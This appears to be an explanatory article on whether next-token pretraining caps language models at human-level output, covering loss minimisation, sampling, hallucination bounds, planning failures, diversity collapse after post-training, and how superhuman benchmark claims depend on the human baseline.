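# Can a language model trained on human text go beyond that text? Average, superhuman and extrapolated output

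## What pretraining does, and why its ceiling is disputed

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train it to predict how documents continue, using an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the web. People wrote most of that text, and researchers have long argued over whether this limits how good the model's output can get. The *ceiling claim* is that a model trained only to predict human text cannot produce work better than human work. Whether this is true depends a good deal on the details of the training.

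### Tokens and contexts

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, called the context, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is cut down to four words. The example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

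These are conditional probabilities, usually written p(w | c), the probability of token w given context c. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should be very likely, and once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" should be very likely too. A model therefore has a separate distribution for each context rather than a single distribution of "what people write", and a user chooses among these distributions by writing a prompt. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

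### The loss and where it is lowest

*Next-token prediction* means training a model to assign high probability to each next token, given the text before it. At every position in a training document, the training program looks up the probability q that the model gave to the token that really came next, and takes its negative logarithm. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The average over a stretch of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

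$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower this number, and repeats this over the whole collection. During training the context always comes from the real document, but in use the model continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur very often in the training text, and that the next word is "Canberra" half the time, "Sydney" 30% of the time and "Melbourne" 20%. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average loss of 1.03. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each has an average loss of 1.55. Because the second model's loss is higher, training will move its weights away from those probabilities, even though they favor the correct answer more strongly.

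Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, set out the general result. Write p for the true probabilities in the source of the text, the *training distribution*, and q for the model's. For any context c, the expected loss splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\left[-\log q(w \mid c)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

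The first term, the entropy of p, measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. With unlimited data and a network able to represent any function, the loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the training distribution, including the probabilities of its errors. Much of the intuition behind the ceiling claim comes from this fact.

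The result holds only for contexts that occur in the training distribution. If nobody would ever have written a question, the model's answer to it does not affect the loss, so that answer depends on the network's architecture and on how training on other text shaped it. Saunshi and colleagues also note that no real model reaches the optimum, because data, network capacity and the optimisation procedure all fall short.

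A model with unlimited capacity, trained on a finite collection of text, would minimize its training loss by matching how often each token followed each context in that text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares these frequencies with the predictions of Pythia, a family of openly released models with up to 12 billion parameters. The test contexts came from the training text, sampled to balance short and long contexts as well as rare and common ones. The model matched the frequencies almost exactly on about 20% of them. The closest matches were mostly boilerplate such as code templates and markup.

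The rest of the sample had a long tail of disagreement between the models and the tally. Some of it came from frequent contexts with many possible continuations, which the models reproduced poorly even after more than 10,000 examples. Much of it came from contexts that occur only once or twice. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" appears once in the corpus, so the tally assigns all the probability to one next token, while the 12-billion-parameter model spread it over many. Such rare contexts are the norm, and Izzo estimates that in a simple random sample of training contexts, at most about 1% would be short enough to occur more often.

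For nearly every context of any length, then, a model has no useful tally to copy and must generalise from other text. Pythia is small by current standards, and larger models generally agreed more closely with the tallies. But long contexts are rare because of how language works, whatever the model's size. On this evidence, a base model is not a lookup table of human sentences, though this does not settle how well it generalises.

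### Sampling and temperature

To generate text, a decoding procedure picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token. *Random sampling* draws a token according to its probability. Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy decoding produces generic, repetitive text, and that random sampling draws from the long tail of unlikely tokens often enough to produce strange sentences.

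The common compromise is a setting called *temperature*. The sampling program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the program squares each probability, so the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the Australian example become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At 0.1, the most likely word has a probability above 0.99. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. At 2, they are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

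In the example, a model that has reached the minimum of its loss names the wrong capital half the time at temperature 1, about a third of the time at 0.5, and never under greedy decoding, all with the same weights. Lowering the temperature helps here only because the right answer is the most common one. If half of the writers had put "Sydney", a low temperature would have made the error nearly certain.

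### Base models and further training

A *base model* has been pretrained but not yet trained further on instructions, ratings or rewards. The chatbots that most people use are not base models. Jurafsky and Martin describe two later stages. In instruction tuning, developers keep training the model with the same cross-entropy loss on a collection of instructions and suitable responses. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two responses is better, and training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses "post-training" for methods that adapt a next-token predictor to useful tasks, and "mid-training" for a more recent addition to these methods.

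Makers of reasoning models add *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces whole answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a *verifier*, anything outside the model that shows whether an output is correct, such as a test suite.

For the claim that pretraining has a ceiling, the important distinction is between imitation and evaluation. Instruction tuning is still imitation, but of better-chosen text. Preference training and reinforcement learning add judgements that one output is better than another, which the pretraining loss lacks. A superhuman result from a system trained in all these stages is therefore weak evidence about what prediction alone can do. A poor result from a base model is also hard to interpret, because it may be due to how the model was sampled.

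### Weights, samples and outside help

People who say that a language model "cannot" do something often confuse three questions: what its weights can compute at all, what it produces under ordinary sampling, and what a search or a reward from outside adds. The answers can differ widely for the same model. Most benchmarks measure what it produces under ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on MATH500, which contains 500 competition problems. The model answered 49.6% correctly with ordinary sampling and 69.0% at a temperature of 0.25. Their method, power sampling, raised this to 74.8% without changing the weights or using a verifier. A copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 78.5%.

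Power sampling favours answers that are probable as a whole, whereas low temperature favours tokens that are probable one at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.44, and another leads to either of two answers with probability 0.28 each. Low temperature favours the second opening, because 0.56 is more than 0.44. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours the first, because 0.44² is 0.19 and the other two squares add up to only 0.16. A program cannot list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate this by repeatedly regenerating an answer from a random point onward and keeping or dropping the new version depending on how probable it is under the model. This takes roughly nine times as many tokens. On these problems, at least, the ordinary score was far below what the model could achieve with the same weights.

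Results differ on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the base model Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Single attempts by ordinary sampling succeeded 10.0% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 19.3%. Power sampling did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling or meaningfully beat greedy decoding. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) likewise reports that, for models of about this size, reinforcement learning with a task reward consistently outperformed methods that only concentrate a model's existing probabilities.

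Two further results from Zhang and colleagues show why the questions need separating. When the base model had 16 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct on 30% of the problems. The model could therefore produce many correct answers that a single sample usually missed, but a user would still need an outside way to tell which attempt was right. The researchers also had the base model write answers, substituting the reinforcement-trained model's token only where the two models' most likely tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement training. The training had changed few token choices, though each change also altered the context for every later token.

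### Sutton and Sutskever

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks the problem is the learning signal. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns from records of a situation and what a person did in it. It can predict what a person would say, which differs from predicting what will happen. In his view, the model has no goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them, and he dismissed next-token prediction as "not a substantive goal". Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, and so no ground truth against which the model could check and correct itself.

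Patel suggested that pretraining might at least supply a starting point, a *prior*, for later learning from experience. Sutton also rejected this, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, and that the training setup has no definition of truth for such a belief to be about. He made an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He also argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, finds a solution to the training problems, but that nothing in it favours solutions that generalise well to new ones.

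Sutton has since moved closer to the ceiling claim. In June 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture*, he said that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it imitates its training data and cannot evaluate its own outputs. He repeated the point at a Shanghai conference in July, where, according to 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning"), he said that learning from human data has reached its limit and cannot generate new knowledge. He was objecting to imitation rather than to AI in general, and in the same speech he cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof, systems for Go and for mathematical proof, as evidence for learning from experience.

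Sutton is right that the pretraining loss has no signal for truth. In the Australian example, nothing marks "Canberra" as true; it is only more frequent. But concluding that pretraining has a ceiling also requires assuming that a system without such a signal cannot give better answers than its sources. The example counts against that assumption, because greedy decoding names the right capital every time even though half of the writers got it wrong.

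In his own reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel grants that pretraining teaches a model what a human was likely to say, but he thinks this obviously helps the model learn from ground truth afterwards. His reason is that reinforcement learning from scratch could not have produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a good answer to the charge that language models are a dead end. But since those models' success depends partly on the later training, it cannot show that prediction alone escapes a ceiling.

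Ilya Sutskever made that stronger claim in March 2023, when he was chief scientist of OpenAI. He told Patel he disputed the idea that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance. He argued that a good enough predictor could extrapolate to a person more capable than any who exists.

AI systems now solve open mathematical problems, but they had much training beyond pretraining. Their success therefore doesn't show that Sutskever is right about how far predicting human text alone can take a model.

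## Whether next-token training aims at the average human

Some versions of the ceiling claim put the limit at the average human. According to a University of South Australia press release (2025), David Cropley, the university's professor of engineering innovation, calculated that language models can reach a creativity of at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cropley described their creative capacity as "capped at the level of an average human". The abstract of his preprint, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, puts the limit somewhat differently, at the boundary between everyday and professional creativity, and attributes it to the mechanism that produces the output.

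PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur level creativity* reports that Cropley applied the standard definition of creativity, which requires a product to be both effective and original, to next-token prediction. If a token's effectiveness is its probability p, its originality is 1 − p, and its creativity is p(1 − p), then its creativity is at most 0.25, reached when p = 0.5. But this limit holds for any probability, so the formula would also cap a great novelist's next word at 0.25. It also scores tokens one at a time, whereas readers judge whole works. A sequence of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a joint probability below one in a billion, so a text made of predictable tokens can still be one that nobody has written before.

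A better argument starts from the fact that the pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the training distribution:

1. Training makes the model reproduce the distribution of human text.
2. Text drawn from that distribution is as good as its authors.
3. So the model's output is, on average, as good as the average author.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than the ceiling claim because it concerns an average. If one author in fifty is brilliant, about one sample in fifty should be brilliant. An equal mixture of authors provably cannot outscore the best of them on average, but the best author's score is much higher than the average author's.

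### Four meanings of "average"

People who call a model's output average may mean any of several things. Suppose a prompt states a lemma and ends with the word "Proof". In this example, with invented numbers, 2% of adults could prove the lemma, and 98% of the proofs in journals are correct but only 50% of those on homework forums are. The training text contains nine forum proofs for every journal proof.

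| Meaning of "average" | In the example | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | An adult chosen at random | 2% |
| The average author of published text | A proof chosen at random from the training text | 55% |
| The average continuation in a given context | A proof under a journal's heading, or one in a forum thread | 98%, or 50% |
| The most typical answer | The single most common proof in that context | All or nothing |

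Next-token training targets the average continuation in a given context. That context includes details such as a journal's heading or a forum's layout, so a model that gave correct proofs a 55% chance everywhere would have a higher loss than one that used those details. The average person has little effect on the loss, because people who cannot prove a lemma rarely publish an attempt.

The output is never a blend. A sample from a mixture of good and bad proofs is either a good proof or a bad one, not a mediocre one.

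The most typical answer can be better or worse than the average one, as in the Australian example. On the forum, the most typical proof would be correct if the correct half all used the same short argument and the other half went wrong in many different ways. *Assistance not usurpation LLMs as catalysts for human originality* does not distinguish the two. It describes language models as selecting the most probable continuation, and concludes that they have an "insurmountable novelty ceiling". That describes greedy decoding, which is one way to use a trained model. A model used this way does not reproduce the distribution of human text, so the argument above does not apply to it.

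The average person is also easy to outscore on some tests. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* describes a comparison of models, including ChatGPT-4 and GeminiPro, with 100,000 people. The test asks for a list of words as unrelated in meaning as possible and is scored by the average semantic distance between them. The models did better than most people, though not all. They were chat models with further training, and listing words is a narrow skill, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining. But it shows that a model can be above the average person without being above every person, a possibility Cropley's phrase leaves out.

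### From the distribution to its quality

A precise form of premise 2 is true. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers any score between 0 and 1 for the quality of a whole text, such as whether a proof is correct. The model's average score can fall below the source's by at most the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. So if premise 1 held exactly, the model's samples would be as good on average as the human texts, provided the prompts came from the same source as the training contexts and the temperature was 1.

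This statement is about texts, however, whereas premise 2 is about authors. A published proof may have taken months of failed attempts and corrections by referees, so it is better than what its author would write in one sitting. A model that matched the distribution of such proofs would have to produce them without the months of work, which is one reason prediction can be harder than writing. Authors also count in proportion to how much they publish. On carefully edited text, a perfect predictor would therefore do better than "as good as the average author" suggests.

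### Errors that the sources did not make

Real models are not perfect predictors, and premise 1 can fail in a way that puts the output below its sources. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a well-trained base model should make errors even if its training text contains none. They compare generating text with a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors. Any base model can do this second task by calling a statement valid when its probability is above a threshold. If the model cannot separate the two well, it must also generate errors:

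$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are at the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

The main example is birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of right to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is tiny, and no pattern in the data allows a model to work out a birthday it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even though every source in this set-up is always right. This follows from an old statistical result that the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of the share not seen at all.

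The bound doesn't apply to every model. One that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly. A model that matched the training distribution exactly would also make none, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it would need a prohibitive amount of data. The argument therefore shows that fitting a distribution from limited data leads to errors, especially about arbitrary facts. It does not imply similar failures where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling or arithmetic.

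### A planning task that defeats next-token training

More data does not always help. In *teacher forcing*, the context during training always comes from the real document. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a small task on which teacher forcing fails. The input lists, in random order, the edges of a graph in which d separate paths lead out of a start node, and names a goal at the end of one path. The model must write out the path from start to goal.

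Working backwards from the goal is easy, because only one edge leads into each node. Working forwards, only the first step is difficult, since every later node has a single edge leading out. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They used 200,000 examples and trained until the models fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about 1/d of the time, the same as guessing.

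Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing offers a shortcut, which they call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. When the training program shows the model the correct previous node, the model can predict the next one by looking up a single edge, without any search. The model quickly learns to predict every node except the first this way, and the first node alone then provides too little information for it to learn the search. To test for the shortcut, they gave the models a random first step, often a wrong one. Nearly all the models then followed that path to its end almost every time. When the researchers reversed the target paths so that the goal came first, even models trained from scratch learned the task.

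All the training answers were correct, so premise 1 fails badly here. It is less clear whether this extends to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured, but did not test, that models would learn to write poor stories for the same reason, since an author may have to decide on a backstory before writing a conflict that appears earlier in the story. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the general conclusion. Small changes, such as hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes during training, make the task learnable with standard next-token methods, although success still fell as the graphs grew.

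Later tests have reproduced the original failure. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used graphs with two paths of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they added. When they trained the model to predict one additional token too, it reached 100% with 500,000 examples. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also found a next-token model stuck at 1/d, or 20%, on graphs with five paths. Diffusion models, which do not have to write from left to right, could solve these graphs.

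But Huang and colleagues also tried trees that branch at every node, where the shortcut doesn't work. On these trees, models trained to predict the next token did begin to learn, and results improved with more data and larger models, though training to predict several tokens still worked better in most settings. The failure seems to occur only when one early decision is hard, everything after it is trivial, and the model has to answer at once. Answering at once matters because a model that first wrote out the path backwards would have no difficult step.

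### How errors grow with length

Another argument for expecting a model's output to be worse than its sources is that mistakes compound. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This calculation assumes that only one answer is acceptable and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the argument describes a failure to carry out a plan, which an outside program could repair by checking the output and backtracking.

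In Rohatgi and colleagues' more careful account, how close next-token training gets to the source depends on whether the class of models being trained includes one that matches the source exactly. If it does, the trained model gets closer to the source as the data grows, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the text. Otherwise, its squared distance from the source can be larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to the number of tokens in the text. For texts of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constants, training could produce a model with a squared distance of 0.1 when the best model's is 0.0001.

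Any training objective that sums a separate loss for each token has this worst case. A method that avoids it exists in theory but is impractical to compute. No real network can represent all the text on the internet exactly, so the unfavourable case is the realistic one. However, the theorem does not establish how close ordinary language comes to the worst case.

Measurements suggest that some growth does occur. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that text from GPT-2 becomes less predictable as it gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text got longer, the models' average loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly,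 while the entropy per token of their own output kept rising. High entropy goes with incoherent text.

Increasing model size narrowed the gap between the two figures only slightly for prose. The gap scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, so a model a hundred times larger would have a gap about 20% smaller on prose and 75% smaller on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the long tail of rare words and ideas in prose. However much text a model is trained on, there are always more items that appeared only once, and generating one of them can disrupt the text that follows.

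Ono Filho (2026) ran a harsher test in *Interrupting the Loop*, giving three base models an opening sentence and blocking the token that ends a document, so that they had to keep writing for 4,500 tokens. Within a few hundred tokens they fell into literal repetition or stock material such as website footers and exam keys. People do not write like this, but the test exaggerates the problem because it forced models to continue when they would normally have stopped. Combining a penalty on repeated words with a new sentence on another subject every few hundred tokens improved the writing over short stretches, but none of the resulting texts was coherent as a whole.

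Growing errors also matter less if a user can sample more than once. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies coverage, which is whether the model gives the responses in the data enough probability that some of them appear among many samples. When the model class includes the source of the data, the paper's bound on coverage improves with more data and lacks the length penalty found in bounds on the loss. A model that usually gets a long answer wrong may therefore still produce a good one in many attempts.

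### Repetitive and typical output

The usual remedy for drifting text is to lower the temperature or otherwise exclude unlikely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that a lower temperature reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text, so the adjusted model gave less probability to what people actually write. Such adjustments are one way to get typical rather than average output.

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured how much of the range of human responses models cover. They asked five models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to list uses for a rope, list unrelated words, and write Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words, and sampled responses at temperatures of 0.3 and 1. A program turned each response into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. They counted a human response as covered if at least one model response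 fell within a set distance of it. For comparison, they measured how well a second human sample of the same size covered the first.

The second human sample covered about 89% of the first on every task. Averaged over all models and temperatures, the models covered 35% of the rope uses, 39% of the word lists and 47% of the fan fiction. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 increased coverage on the rope task from 21% to 50%, but also moved more responses outside the human range. The models fell furthest short on unusual responses, those far from the centre of the human sample. In fan fiction, they more often missed passages with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

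The comparison has two limits. The human stories were excerpts written for a fan community, not replies to the models' prompt. Sampling one model thousands of times is also different from asking many people, since one person asked thousands of times would repeat themselves too. Pooling the outputs of several models partly addresses the second limit, and the pool still covered less than the human sample.

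Repetition is easier to see in a very large sample. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1,130,888 English poems from 16 open-weight models. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had models write the requests so that the wording would vary. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and models in the Ministral family opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Some repetition was specific to one model family. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%.

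For each model, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all uses of rhyming pairs. In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the figure was 12%. The human collection is much smaller and has a different mix of forms, so the comparison is only approximate. The models could also produce far more rhymes than they usually used. Even the most limited model rhymed 3,794 different words within two lines of each other, and larger models rhymed more.

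These two studies don't support the ceiling argument. A model that reproduced the distribution of human responses should cover about as much of it, including the unusual responses, as a second human sample does. These models covered about half as much and exaggerate what is common in human writing, so premise 1 is false of them.

### Whether further training causes the narrowing

All the models in both studies were instruction-tuned, so the studies cannot show that next-token pretraining makes output typical. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base models with their official instruction-tuned versions on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The tuned versions wrote much less varied stories, even when prompted to brainstorm first or to produce several different stories at once. Under most of these methods, larger tuned models were less varied than smaller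 ones. Cao and colleagues likewise found that instruction tuning lowers entropy, and that it lowers it too much in the largest models.

The clearest evidence on the cause comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The researchers examined the 7-billion-parameter models of the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they drew 16 outputs and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. A reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and a version for following general instructions kept 34%. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

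Most of the drop in diversity therefore came from the stages in between. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity in instruction tuning alone, using training examples from only two other models. The general version, tuned on more varied sources, had lost 38% by the end of the same stage and lost another 23% in preference training. Its tuning started from the already narrowed reasoning version, so the two figures are not independent, but the broader examples apparently restored some of the variety. Instruction tuning has the same training objective as pretraining, which suggests that the narrowing depends more on what the model imitates than on next-token prediction itself.

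Some of the lost diversity was also worth losing, because wrong answers vary more than right ones. Karouzos and colleagues isolated this effect on six tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. In creative writing, the number of effectively distinct stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

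## What superhuman performance on a task means

The ceiling claim compares a model's output with human work. Because people differ, the comparison needs a rule that turns many people's answers into one standard. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives four such rules for questions with numerical answers. He squares the difference between an answer and the truth, and averages this error over all the questions. A machine passes a standard if its average error is no larger than the human figure. Writing a for the right answer, hᵢ for the answer of person i, and n for the number of people, the four human figures are:

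$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average person:} \quad & \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{E}\left[(a-h_i)^2\right] \\
\text{averaged answer:} \quad & \mathbb{E}\left[\left(a-\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\right)^2\right] \\
\text{best individual:} \quad & \min_i \, \mathbb{E}\left[(a-h_i)^2\right] \\
\text{best individual on each question:} \quad & \mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \, (a-h_i)^2\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The error of the averaged answer is never larger than the average person's error, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Suppose a mountain is 1,000 metres high and two people guess 900 and 1,200. Their squared errors are 10,000 and 40,000, which average 25,000, while the mean guess of 1,050 has a squared error of 2,500. The mean guess is also closer than either person's guess. If the first person had guessed 1,000, they would have beaten the mean guess, so averaging can do better or worse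 than the best individual.

Taking the best answer to each question is at least as hard to match as the best individual, since a different person can supply each answer. Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily pass the other three standards, by reducing noise and combining expertise. (When the people are the sources of a model's own training data, beating the best of them on average is called transcendence.)

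A fifth standard is that the machine correctly answers a question that every person gets wrong. It applies to single questions rather than an average, so a machine can meet it while doing badly overall.

### What a total score hides

Suppose three people, A, B and C, answer five true-or-false questions. A gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right, B gets 1 and 2 right, and C gets 1 and 4 right. A machine gets 1, 2, 3 and 5 right.

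| | Questions right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 3, 2 and 2 out of 5 | 47% |
| Majority vote | 1, 2 | 40% |
| Best individual (A) | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| Best individual on each question | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% |
| Machine | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 80% |

The majority vote does worse than the average person here, which cannot happen when people average numerical guesses and the measure is squared error. On question 3 the other two people outvote A, and on question 4 the other two outvote C.

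The machine's 80% equals the best score the three people could have achieved by pooling their knowledge. But the machine missed a question that C could answer and correctly answered one that none of the three could. A second machine, right on questions 1 to 4, would have the same score without answering any question the people couldn't. A third, right only on question 5, would score 20%, less than any of the people, and would still meet the fifth standard.

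A machine's total score proves that it went beyond everyone only when it is higher than the pooled human score. Otherwise, a reader needs the results for each question. Even then, one correct answer proves little on a true-or-false test, where a guess is right half the time.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* shows that whether a model counts as superhuman can depend on which human score it is compared with. In its test, eight teams made up of about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 difficult problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading system on the benchmark, scored 22%. This was better than the average team but below the share of problems that at least one team solved, so Epoch AI did not consider it unambiguously superhuman.

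The pooled standard also gets harder as more people take part, because each new team may solve something that the others missed. With eighty teams instead of eight, the same model would have looked further behind. Pooling gives the humans several attempts at each problem, so the comparable figure for a model is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, with k equal to the number of teams.

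### Who the humans were

Cunningham cites results on MATH, a set of competition problems. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best model at the time scored 84%, so whether it was superhuman depended on whose score was used as the *human baseline*, the measured human performance that a model is compared with.

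Testing the ceiling claim requires comparing a model with the people who wrote its training text, but most benchmarks compare it with other people. A model can beat crowdworkers at reading comprehension without writing as well as the textbook authors it learned from.

Early claims of superhuman language understanding often relied on weak human baselines. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. The best systems had overtaken the human score on six of them. On most of the tasks, the systems answered the whole test set, while the humans answered only a sample. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test.

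The human scores also measured different things. Most came from a majority vote among several people, but for one task, its creators averaged the individual scores. A single leaderboard therefore mixed two of Cunningham's standards. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low pay on the $3.60 task partly explains the large gap between humans and machines there.

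On another task, a reading test called MultiRC, the humans got 18.2% of the true-or-false judgements wrong. Their pay was unknown, but faults in the answer key caused some of these errors. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the key marked "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence neither established nor ruled out superhuman ability.

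They recommended training and paying human participants properly, and publishing every individual answer, which would let readers work out all five standards themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in chemistry and biology, turns similar advice into a checklist. Developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. They should report any differences between the human test and the model's, and justify any summary figure for human performance that is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and give another reference point.

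### Time, tools and preparation

Stronger baselines still differ in what people are allowed to do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), people had eight hours to score as high as they could on one group of tasks. A model succeeded if it reached the mean score of those who had spent between seven and nine hours. These people had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores, so a successful model had matched an average expert with AI help.

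*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets a harder standard. It measures how well models choose experiments in AI research, with a separate AI agent doing the programming, and compares them with the best attempt by a human expert on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The experts had the same computing budget and programming agent as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

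This baseline approximates the best individual on each task, but only among the few people who tried it, so another expert might have done better. However, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly because of salary, while an attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best-performing model, cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the models might do considerably better with equal spending.

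Small changes in the conditions can reverse the ranking. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 was 1.12 times as efficient as the experts. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the model, its efficiency fell to 0.54 times the experts' level, though with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had access to the scoring method, so the lower figure probably underrates the model relative to experts working without it.

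### Speed, consistency and breadth

A model can match an expert's result sooner, or get a better result in the same time. TasteVal measures these separately. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A second measure compares final results, regardless of how long they took. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, while their final results relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months on the same tasks.

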